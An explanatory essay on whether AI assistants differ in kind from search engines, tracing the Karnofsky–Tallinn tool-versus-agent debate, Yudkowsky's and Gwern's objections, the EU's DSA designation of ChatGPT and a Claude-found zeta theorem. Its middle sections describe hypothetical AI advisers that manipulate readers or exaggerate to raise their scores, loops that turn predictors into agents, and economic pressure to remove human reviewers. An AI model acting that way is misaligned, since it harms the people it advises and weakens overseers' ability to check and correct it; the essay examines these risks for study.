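# AI Analysis Tools, Search Engines and the Neutrality of Algorithms

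## What search engines, data mining and AI assistants do

An AI analysis tool is a computer system that examines data or answers questions and leaves a person to act on the result. Some people think such a tool is like Google Search, however powerful it becomes, and that any danger comes from the person who uses it. Others think that fast, expert and plentiful advice creates risks that search engines never did, and that no algorithm is neutral with respect to how it is used. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated an early version of this question by email. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that nearly all software makes predictions and suggestions for a human partner, and he expected advanced AI to do the same. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought that the risk of misuse was too high and that a developer could easily turn such a system into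 one that acts by itself.

If an AI assistant is legally just another search engine, the existing rules for search engines may be enough, and the authorities can concentrate on users who do harm. If it is something else, legislators may need new rules, some of which would bind the maker before anyone had misused the product. The European Commission's notice *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026) placed ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, among the "very large online search engines", a category in the EU's law on online services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and public security. It must also undergo a yearly outside audit, and can be fined up to 6% of global annual revenue for a breach, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

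### One medical question in three systems

Suppose a patient has high blood pressure and asthma, and the doctor is choosing among three common blood-pressure medicines: amlodipine, lisinopril and propranolol. Propranolol can narrow the airways, so it is a poor choice for someone with asthma. Lisinopril sometimes causes a dry cough. The doctor partly remembers this and wants to check.

A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of existing documents. Most of the work happens before the doctor types anything. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. During crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. During indexing, software analyses the text, titles and images of each page, groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page of each group, and stores the results in a large database. Serving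 begins when the user enters a query. Software then finds matching pages in the index and orders them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. Many pages never reach the serving stage. Site owners can block the crawlers, and Google does not promise to index a page even if it follows all the guidelines.

The search engine gives the doctor a ranked page of links, perhaps to a drug leaflet, a hospital guideline, a patient forum and an article comparing two of the three medicines. The doctor still has to open them, find the relevant lines, notice the asthma warning in the propranolol leaflet, decide how much a guideline should outweigh a forum post, compare the three medicines unaided, choose one and write the prescription.

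Data mining is the automated search for patterns in large sets of records, often to flag people or events for attention. Here the records are the hospital's own files on past patients. An analyst picks an outcome to predict, say an emergency admission within a year, and fits a statistical model relating it to age, diagnoses and medicines taken. The analyst then runs the new patient's details through the model once for each of the three medicines and gets three scores, such as a 5% risk with amlodipine, 6% with lisinopril and 3% with propranolol.

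In this invented case, the worst medicine has the lowest score. Doctors avoid giving propranolol to people with asthma, so the few such patients in the files probably had very mild asthma, and they did well. The score reflects which patients got the drug as much as what the drug does, and the small number of patients makes it less reliable still. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that the model may give no signal that it is in one. A patient with two conditions is often a rare situation. The user of a data-mining system therefore has little to read, but must judge where the records came from, who is missing from them, and whether a difference between two scores means anything. The doctor must still choose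 and prescribe the medicine.

An AI assistant is a system built on a large language model that writes an answer to a question instead of only pointing to documents. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a compact account of the model at its core. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes it as a probability model of sequences of symbols. For a text of n words (strictly, words or pieces of words), current models estimate

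P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to make the probability of a huge body of existing text as high as possible. When the doctor types a question, the question supplies the opening words, and the program draws the words of the answer one after another from the estimated probabilities.

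Quite likely, nobody ever wrote down the doctor's exact question. The model can still respond because of what statisticians call smoothing. It treats contexts that look different as similar, so a question about "asthma" and one about "reactive airways" lead to similar answers. Smoothing also discards distinctions. The distinction between propranolol and related drugs that act mainly on the heart could matter here, and an answer that blurs it may still read perfectly well. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, attribute the assistants' confident errors to the basic procedure, which samples likely text and contains no test for truth. That describes the core model better than a finished product. Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers and connect it to other software, above all to search.

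Farrell and Shalizi note that the largest models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. A safety warning issued last month will therefore be missing from the model itself, but an assistant that can search the web may find it. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a language model in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, splits one question into many related searches and writes a single response with supporting links. For the doctor's question, the model might search for each medicine together with asthma, for current guidelines, and for recent warnings. It might then write a four-sentence answer that rules out propranolol, mentions the cough, and suggests amlodipine.

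By this point the software has done the reading and comparing and proposed a judgement. The doctor still has to check that the linked pages support the answer, supply whatever the question left out (a pregnancy, a kidney problem, another medicine), and decide whether to follow the advice. But the checking is easy to skip, and some people may skip it. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) mentions a Pew study in which people clicked on ordinary results less often when an AI summary appeared. The study did not establish that the summaries caused this. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway.

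All three systems give users access to information that other people produced. For this reason, Shalizi calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" and likens them to library card catalogues. But Farrell and colleagues, including Shalizi, add that catalogues and internet search summarise what people have written, while large models can also reorganise and reconstruct it, as the assistant did when it wrote four new sentences in answer to the doctor's question.

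### Passive tools and agents

In all three versions of the story, the doctor writes the prescription. Each system is therefore a passive tool, which calculates and reports but leaves every further action to a person. An agent carries out actions itself in pursuit of a goal. A program that lists the three medicines with a score and a reason for each is a passive tool, but it would be an agent if it picked one and sent the order to the pharmacy.

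The distinction between tools and agents owes much to a 2012 essay in which Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He described each as a short set of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and other good options. An agent's next step is "Execute Action A." Karnofsky's model for the tool was Google Maps, which displays a route but does not drive the car.

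This definition sets no limit on how good the calculation is, so a system could outperform every doctor and still be a passive tool. It also applies to how people set a program up, so the same program can be a tool or an agent. Karnofsky's example was Watson, the IBM system that competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. On the show it gave its answers by itself, as an agent would, but its operators could have had it display its best candidate answers with their scores and let a person choose.

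The line is hard to find in products on sale in 2026, because search engines now write answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Business Standard's *Why Google's AI Search rollout may change how people navigate internet* (2026). AI Mode has passed one billion, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), the list of products from its developer conference. At the same event, Google merged the two features so users can move from a results page to a conversation without leaving Search.

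Google also announced "information agents" inside Search, which continuously monitor the web for changes on a subject the user chooses and send a written update, "with the ability to take action". A separate product, Gemini Spark, works in the background on the user's behalf, and Google designed it to check with the user before major actions. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model for answering questions in AI Mode, and used the same model to build an agent that can browse the web, run code and manage files for software developers. Whether the model served as a tool or as an agent depended on the software around it and on what people allowed it to do.

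Tallinn had foreseen something like this. In the emails, he argued that a developer could turn a question-answering system into an agent by adding a simple loop, a "master" program that repeatedly queries the system about what to do and then does it. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true, but he expected people to hold off until they were very confident that it was safe. Google's launch of Spark partly supports both views. The company described the product as very early in its development and started with trusted testers, but it planned to open a trial version to paying subscribers in the United States the following week.

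Assistants have taken over the work of search engines, which is how ChatGPT came under the EU's rules. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT fits this definition because it can search the web, and some 159.1 million people in the EU use it that way each month. But many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function, as a system related to the search function, but they consider this unsettled. So if the doctor asked ChatGPT the same question on two days, it could search the web on one and answer from the trained model alone on the other, and only the search would clearly fall under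 the designation.

### Two questions that the debate merges

Arguments about whether an AI assistant is "just a search engine" often combine two independent questions. The first is whether the assistant differs enough from search engines and data mining to need another category or other rules. The second is whether the assistant is neither good nor bad in itself, so that only its uses can be judged, as the value-neutrality thesis holds for technology in general.

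Farrell and colleagues similarly class large models with writing, print and markets, but treat the size of the models' effects as a separate question. They note that steam power can change a culture even though it is not a technology for passing culture on. Wikipedia was a new technology for passing on culture, but its effects may have been limited. Newness is a poor guide to how much change a technology will bring, and presumably to how much harm it will do.

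Software can be dangerous even if it works like a familiar tool. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed an imaginary system that would work like Google Maps but could plan anything, including how to gain power. Karnofsky put it in the same class as existing software, but also called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help greedy or malicious users get whatever they wanted. Tallinn agreed that the risk of misuse made such a system unsafe, and added the risk of bugs. They disagreed mainly about whether the first very advanced AI would take this passive form and whether it would stay that way.

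Other combinations of these views are just as coherent. A critic can deny that an ordinary search engine is neutral, because any ranking by "quality" and "relevance" depends on someone's choices, and think AI assistants are no different in this respect. Someone else can consider the language model the greatest novelty since the printing press and still blame every harm on the people who use it.

Grouping these tools together does the most damage when people conclude that, because an AI assistant is the same sort of thing as Google, only its user needs restraining. That follows only if the makers of search engines have no duties of their own, and in the EU they do. OpenAI's obligations there grew because the European Commission decided that ChatGPT was a search engine.

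## The argument that a tool which only reports is like Google Maps

The comparison between advanced AI and Google Maps grew out of a disagreement about a charity, the Singularity Institute. In 2011 Karnofsky doubted that its research would ever be useful, while Tallinn thought it was one of the few groups doing serious work on AI safety. They spoke by phone on 10 May, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until 24 June.

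The institute's researchers wanted to learn how to give a very powerful AI goals that would be safe for people. Karnofsky wondered why it needed goals. If a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers could have it only report the results. He compared prediction with arithmetic. Once people knew how to make a computer do arithmetic, it outperformed them almost immediately, without rewriting its own code. Someone who understood prediction equally well might write a program that outperformed people at that too.

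### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky and Tallinn understood each other better once Karnofsky wrote his idea down as code. His first version, on 13 May, had two lines. One computed a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other printed it. Five days later he sent a longer version, which he called the "Google Maps AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. The program has four steps:

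1. Work out what the user wants, and turn it into a scoring function U.
2. Take each action a from a fixed list, and use a fixed set of data D to predict its outcome, f(a, D).
3. Score each predicted outcome, U(f(a, D)), and remember the action with the highest score so far.
4. Show the user the winning action, with predictions of what would happen at various times and under various assumptions.

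Say a traveller wants to reach the airport quickly and dislikes paying tolls. U might subtract one point per minute and ten points for a toll. The motorway takes 40 minutes and has a toll, so it scores −50. The back roads take 48 minutes and score −48, and the city centre takes an hour and scores −60. The program reports the back roads, but the traveller still has to drive there. If the traveller decides that the toll doesn't matter, the motorway scores −40 and the program reports it instead.

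Karnofsky thought f was the only part that would need to do anything people and computers couldn't already do. He imagined it predicting the way humans do, but with better hardware and more data.

Karnofsky developed the idea in his 2012 essay. A reader reposted its passage on tools as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, Karnofsky argued that people should expect AGI to work this way by default, and that describing such a program as "wanting" anything is a category error. Its instructions are to score options and display them, so he saw no reason for it to trick the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012).

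As a set of premises, Karnofsky's argument looks like this:

1. The program calculates and reports.
2. A report does nothing until a person acts on it.
3. Nearly all software already works this way.
4. More predictive power does not alter this structure.

If a tool that only reports is the same kind of thing as Google Maps, then a very powerful one is too, and how dangerous it is depends on who uses it.

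That conclusion isn't reassuring, and Karnofsky didn't intend it to be. In 2011 he called the program "enormously dangerous", thinking of an owner who would use it to develop superweapons and take control of the world. He thought the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win. In 2012 he wrote that an AGI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than one in agent mode, but something can be much safer than a superhuman agent and still be very dangerous. He thought the danger came from the people using the program, and he expected a well-meaning user to be safe.

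### What happens inside the prediction

The claim that the program merely calculates depends on f, which is only a name for whatever produces superhuman predictions. The other steps are easy to follow, but nobody in 2011 knew what f would be. Tallinn worried about this function and called it "a rug" that hid all the potential problems.

Tallinn proposed a test in which someone asks the program a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The program has powerful components that work towards an answer, and it may have a better model of physics than its makers do. Tallinn wanted designers to explain what would prevent this work from having harmful side effects. In a phone call, he had given an extreme example in which the machine turns the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer.

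Karnofsky replied that to compare courses of action, a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing it. People do the same when they think before they act. He saw f as a formula, and computers already ran complicated formulas on complicated data without interfering in the world.

Other critics objected that good predictions need fresh data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered in the 2012 essay that the program takes its data as fixed. He added that its makers might allow it a few simple and safe ways to look things up, and that it could tell the user what else to collect and why. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly proposes a Predictor that only estimates and separate software, the Scaffold, that runs searches and database lookups under rules that people can audit. The results may inform the current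 answer, but training must not teach the Predictor to steer the world through its lookups.

Karnofsky's reply works best for the kind of program he expected, one whose method of prediction people have designed and understand. Language models are developed differently, since nobody writes their prediction function line by line. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern admits to having thought the danger of a planner hidden inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could imitate agents well although it was trained only to predict text. This means a developer can't rule out agent-like behaviour just because a system is a predictor, though it doesn't show that a predictor can act in the world by itself.

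### Turning a report into an action

The simplest objection to the claim that a report does nothing until a person acts on it is that a program could act on it instead. Tallinn's example is a "master" program that would query the predictor to find which data packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, send them, and repeat the process. The predictor would be unchanged, and no person would read its reports.

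Karnofsky conceded most of this, but he doubted that a program which could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded human with a body. He also thought connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A year later, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers were generally more eager to build self-driving cars than to improve Google Maps.

The person may be missing for a more ordinary reason, which is that the tool reports to another program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request, "human or AI". In one of its examples, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which then asks a specialised medical agent for information and receives its report. The premise should therefore say that a report does nothing until someone or something acts on it, which is much less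 reassuring.

Reports also affect the world through the people who read them. Gwern notes that drivers who follow Google Maps and similar services change the traffic, and may make it worse in a whole neighbourhood even though each driver freely chose a route. Yudkowsky repeats an example from a reader of Karnofsky's essay, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will die soon whatever happens. The patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost, so the answer gets a high score. Although the program only reports, it chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

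*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a way to score advice without rewarding exaggeration. Suppose a plan would save a company $10 million if the directors adopted it. They adopt it half the time if the system describes it accurately, and 90% of the time if the system exaggerates. If developers score the advice by its expected result, accuracy scores 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million and exaggeration scores 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million, so the system learns to exaggerate. If they instead score it by the result given that the directors adopt the plan, both descriptions score $10 million, so the system gains nothing by exaggerating.

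This answers the worry about manipulation only if developers choose that way of scoring and stick to it. Drexler expected competition to push them away from it, because the most popular adviser may be the most appealing one, and the most appealing advice will often be harmful. Developers train today's assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards advice for pleasing its reader and so is closer to what Drexler feared than to what he recommended.

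### Why people take themselves out of the loop

Karnofsky based his case for expecting tools largely on the software he already knew. Yudkowsky thought he had overlooked the software that people don't usually notice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without waiting for anyone's approval. Factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In most software, he argued, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

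These examples refute the claim that software usually waits for a person before acting. They are less effective against Karnofsky's weaker claim that programmers could have most software display its choice instead of carrying it out. A trading program could show each order to a trader first, but it would lose money, so the dispute depends on what people have reason to build.

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

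1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. However fast the software gets, the slow half remains, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. A step that takes only 10% of the time matters far less. Removing it altogether raises output by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%.

The pressure to remove the person grows because of the same arithmetic. In one hypothetical office process, software takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a reviewer takes five minutes to approve it.

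| Speed of the software | Software's time | Reviewer's time | Total time | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5 min | 5 min | 10 min | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 30 s | 5 min | 5 min 30 s | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 3 s | 5 min | 5 min 3 s | 101 times faster |

The reviewer takes the same time in every row. Improving the software from 10 to 100 times its original speed saves only 27 seconds, while removing the reviewer after that saves five minutes. A manager who at first saw no reason to automate the approval may later find it hard to resist automating it, even if the automatic version makes somewhat more mistakes.

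The person may also stop improving the results. Gwern traces this in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the program and picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

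Chess is a closed game with a clear winner, so it probably overstates how soon people become useless elsewhere. Drexler accepts that there is pressure for fast "tactical" actions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, but not for fast strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is less urgency, and people may disagree about what counts as success. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose from them quickly when necessary. A government can even plan a very fast response years in advance, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons. Amdahl's law supports him, since a week's deliberation adds well under 1% to the total time for a strategy that takes five years to carry out.

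Tallinn had suggested in 2011 that competition would make rival owners want to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly relevant, since the first owner to use such a system ruthlessly would already have won. In the 2012 essay he added that a programmer who released an agent to win a race would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. He concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which concedes that some people would want to launch them.

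### Advice that its user cannot check

Yudkowsky's most important objection is to the claim that making a tool more powerful does not change its structure. He agreed that a planner could show its plans to a person, but asked what the person would gain from seeing them.

Yudkowsky began with the loop in Karnofsky's program, which tries every possible action. Google Maps can't check every route, and a planner for the whole world couldn't check every plan. Such a planner has to search selectively and settle for a good answer, so its suggestions depend on both what the user asked for and which answers its search method finds easily. Yudkowsky also counted four components that Karnofsky had named but not explained: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

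The last of these gets harder as the planner improves. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will produce a protein that cures cancer, human experts may be unable to verify even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. The user can then only take the answer on faith or do without it. If designers respond by scoring plans for how understandable they are, the scoring rewards the program for choosing explanations by their effect on the user, which is the same problem as in the case of the despairing patient.

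Karnofsky replied in the comments that software developers solve this problem all the time. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen lets him see what a route involves. He proposed treating a powerful planner the same way. It would print its plan, and people would question it about the consequences and adjust the scoring until the plan looked safe. They would then carry out the plan by other means, and automate more only after many successes. He thought this was safer than trying to prove a design safe on paper before anyone had run it.

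Yudkowsky doubted that Google Maps was a useful comparison. The winning entry in a competition to improve Netflix's film recommendations had blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it recommended a film than why Google Maps recommended a route. Karnofsky guessed that the entry's developers had good interfaces for finding this out. Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it and then treats the matter as settled.

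Part of the disagreement is about what a user needs to check. Many answers are easier to test than to find. A driver can follow a suggested route without knowing how the software chose it, and a chemist can make a suggested molecule and see what it does. But when the only test is to carry out the plan, and a mistake would be irreversible, a good display is no substitute for knowing why the plan should work. The program still has the same four steps and the person still presses the button, but the person's approval is much weaker evidence that the plan is good.

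Gwern has a different objection to the claim that power and structure are independent. An agent that takes no actions apart from communicating is a tool, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when actions help. It may do much better, because actions such as choosing which data to study, which experiment to run next, or how long to work on a problem can help a system learn more from the same resources. If so, a developer who wants the most powerful reporting system will have to build something that acts, if only on its own data and calculations. Karnofsky's structure could survive as an outer rule that the system does nothing else without a person's approval, but the claim that the system inside that rule is only a calculation would be harder to defend.

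### Tools and agents by 2026

Opinions were still divided in April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. The LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in AI that generates text and images, but judged that Gwern was winning in the end because people were trying to turn these systems into agents as fast as they could. On another forum, a commenter under a post with the same title thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". The commenter said models had become much more general than believers in tools expected, yet were, surprisingly, "extremely non-agentic".

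By 2026 the leading developers were selling their models as agents, and customers were using them that way. The method for turning a model into an agent is much like Tallinn's loop. A language model produces text, which can include a command, such as an instruction to open a web page or change a file. Other software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. In Tallinn's 2011 version, the master program supplied the goal and the questions, whereas now the model determines what to do next. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects many definitions of agents, including Anthropic's from 2024, which describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes".

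This history refutes Karnofsky's forecast that people would hold off until they were very confident of safety. Tallinn had put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first AGI would only report, without side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind. Karnofsky did not fully accept that scenario as his own position, and thought it more likely that narrower AI would change the situation first. His premise that nearly all software works as a tool has held up worst, and it was his main reason for expecting AGI to be one.

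The claim that a report needs someone or something to act on it still holds. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 software functions that developers publish for agents. It sorts them by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action, and notes that agents without any functions for acting have limited direct impact. A company can let a model edit files for one customer and restrict the same model to answering questions for another. So the spread of agents doesn't show that a tool that only reports was already an agent, or that greater ability forces a model to act.

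*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the language models that students use to write term papers as tools, and describes agents as "actors". If the same model can be either, that changes what follows from the argument. The model's danger then depends on both the person who types the request and the people who connect it to email, bank accounts or laboratory equipment, who often work for the developer. Karnofsky's term "user" covered all of these people, which was reasonable for an imaginary program with a single owner. For a commercial product with millions of customers, the term obscures the most important decision, which is what to connect the model to.

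### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky lost much of his confidence in the argument within four years. He had suspected that experts ignored the institute's warnings because they already had a good answer, and his best guess was that this answer was the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he no longer believed this. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researchers respond to it with his argument. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

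He also had technical reasons, which he gave in Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. One was the rise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thought this method might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. The other was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. In 2012 he had considered both possibilities and thought them unlikely.

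The first of these reasons undermines Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would come as a tool, and the second supports Yudkowsky's doubt that users could check what a powerful planner told them. Neither reason affects the definition of a tool. Karnofsky still saw some potential in the approach, but also a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

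## What would count as a difference in kind

People can agree on every fact about an AI assistant and still disagree about whether it is a different kind of thing from a search engine. A removal firm groups a piano with wardrobes, and a music teacher groups it with violins. Neither is mistaken, because the firm cares about weight and the teacher cares about sound. Engineers, users, historians and legislators also sort AI systems for different purposes, so no single test will suit them all. There are at least four candidates:

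1. By mechanism, a new system is different in kind if it produces its output through an operation that the old one never performs, and not just through the same operation done faster or on more data.
2. By function, it is different in kind if it completes a step of the user's task that users of the old system always had to complete themselves.
3. By effects, it is different in kind if someone who knew what the old system did to society, and how much more people would use the new one, would still predict the wrong sorts of effects.
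4. By rules, it is different in kind if a rule written for the old system relied on some fact that is not true of the new one, so that the rule no longer does its job.

Whether two systems differ in kind can depend on the test used. When a library moves its card catalogue onto a computer, the mechanism changes completely, but readers still get a shelf number and have to fetch the book and read it. A printed pamphlet did the same job for its reader as a handwritten copy, but Farrell and colleagues credit 18th-century advances in printing with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, which few people would have predicted from the work of scribes. A town that allows bicycles on a footpath because they are slow may need a different rule for electric bicycles, even though both take their riders to the same places.

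ChatGPT also gives a mixed result. It differs in mechanism from a traditional search engine, which looks up an index, because it composes text word by word. But the European Commission applied its existing rules for very large search engines to ChatGPT, so it evidently thought those rules still worked.

### The view that AI models are like libraries and markets

In her essay *Stone Soup AI* (quoted in Willison 2025), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik groups language models with "writing, print, pictures, libraries, internet search engines, and Wikipedia". She calls them all cultural technologies because they let people use information that other people have created. She later developed the idea in *Science* with Farrell, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans.

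Shalizi explains that every technology passes from person to person, but a cultural technology, such as writing or sound recording, changes how people pass things on. An assistant asked for a job application letter draws on thousands of letters by earlier applicants and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and Shalizi point out that someone with the right access to the model and its training text can trace an output back to individual documents and their authors. An assistant's answer connects the reader to the work of many people, while a library catalogue card connects the reader to the work of one author.

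The group also compares large models with markets and bureaucracies, which work by simplifying. A builder who buys copper pipe needs to know the price, but not that a mine has closed, because the price already reflects the closure. A language model similarly simplifies a huge body of text, keeping some patterns and losing others. Farrell and Shalizi think models are nothing more than this kind of simplification, but they still find it astonishing that people can now use a representation of a whole body of culture by typing ordinary sentences.

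This is a claim about function. Shalizi makes clear that his argument does not depend on how current models work inside, and he would like to see whether quite different statistical methods could do the same job. He has never denied that a neural network is nothing like a drawer of cards, so an engineer who pointed this out would be right but would not be contradicting him.

The classification also does not imply small effects. Farrell and colleagues write that seeing models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because print, markets and bureaucracies helped to transform whole societies in the 18th and 19th centuries. They leave open whether AI will change as much.

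Farrell and Shalizi give an example of how such a technology can hurt people. In 19th-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the result under a better grade. Farmers felt robbed, but the scheme looked technical and they had trouble explaining what was wrong with it. Farrell and Shalizi expect some people who lose out because of AI to have the same trouble.

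Farrell and colleagues offer little support for leaving AI assistants unregulated because they are "just another Google." They observe that earlier technologies of this kind needed new institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking, and that people had to work hard to create them. They think models resemble older technologies in function, which leaves open whether they differ in effects or rules.

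The class is also very broad. It includes both print and markets, which need different rules, since libel law does nothing to stop a run on a bank. A legislator who knows that an AI assistant belongs to the class can infer that the assistant could matter a great deal, but not which rules it needs.

### What a catalogue leaves to its reader

Those who think that assistants differ in kind from search engines usually start with what an assistant does for an individual user. Most of the pages that a search engine lists are written for readers in general, and the user has to work out how they apply to their own case. An assistant can apply them to whatever details the user supplies. Farrell and Shalizi accept this, and give the example of a language model explaining in detail how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to makers of ball bearings, although senior officials may never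 have written guidance about ball bearings.

An assistant can also find the error when something has gone wrong. Suppose a cyclist rides 30 km to a village at 15 km/h and 30 km back at 30 km/h. Beforehand, she averaged the two speeds to get 22.5 km/h and expected the trip to take 2 hours and 40 minutes, but it took 3 hours. A search engine will find a good page on average speeds if she already suspects the averaging, but if she suspects the wind, it will return pages about wind. An assistant given her calculation can point to the line where she averaged the speeds and explain that she spent two hours at the slower speed and only one at the faster, so her true average was 20 km/h.

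Both abilities count as differences by function, because the assistant completes a step that the search engine leaves to its user. A good librarian does these things too, but a defender of the library comparison who makes this point is comparing the assistant with the librarian rather than the catalogue. This point also leaves open how well assistants do these things, which researchers can measure by giving some people a model and others only internet search.

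Critics' strongest claim is that an assistant can produce results found in no document. In a weak sense this is true of almost everything it writes, since nobody has put exactly those words in that order before. A more demanding version of the claim is that the assistant can correctly answer a question that no existing document answers.

### A theorem that was in no paper

In August 2026, Anthropic published a mathematical result that makes a good test, because the company described how its language model, Claude, had found the result and which papers Claude had used. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of this function that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had not proved this, but over the decades they had shown that at least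 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to try to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going".

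The proof combines earlier work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying the zeros that depended on the Riemann hypothesis being true. In a recent series of papers, other mathematicians showed how to use his methods without that assumption. Claude joined these papers to one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It built a space of functions in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line contribute a negative part, and used an inequality to limit how these parts can be divided.

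A simple inequality of this sort shows why that can help. If some numbers have a positive sum S and their squares add up to Q, then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. For example, if the numbers add up to 6 and their squares add up to 9, we can tell that at least 36/9 = 4 of them are positive without seeing any of them individually.

Claude's copies downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. That could not rule out an obscure publication, but two experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper. Goldston had co-written some of the work it relied on, and both would probably have known of an earlier proof of such a large improvement. Claude also helped write a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This establishes that the proof is correct, though not that it is new.

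By function, the AI system differed in kind from a search engine because it found how earlier papers fitted together. A defender of the library comparison can say that those papers already contained the main ingredients, but most human proofs also combine earlier papers, and we don't regard them as mere retrieval. Anyone with a search engine could have found the papers, yet the record had stayed at 41.6% because the step of combining them was missing.

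The system that took this step was an agent, since it ran programs and managed its own copies. The result is therefore better evidence about what language models can do than about what a passive tool can do. However, the system only calculated, read and wrote, and it produced a paper for people to read.

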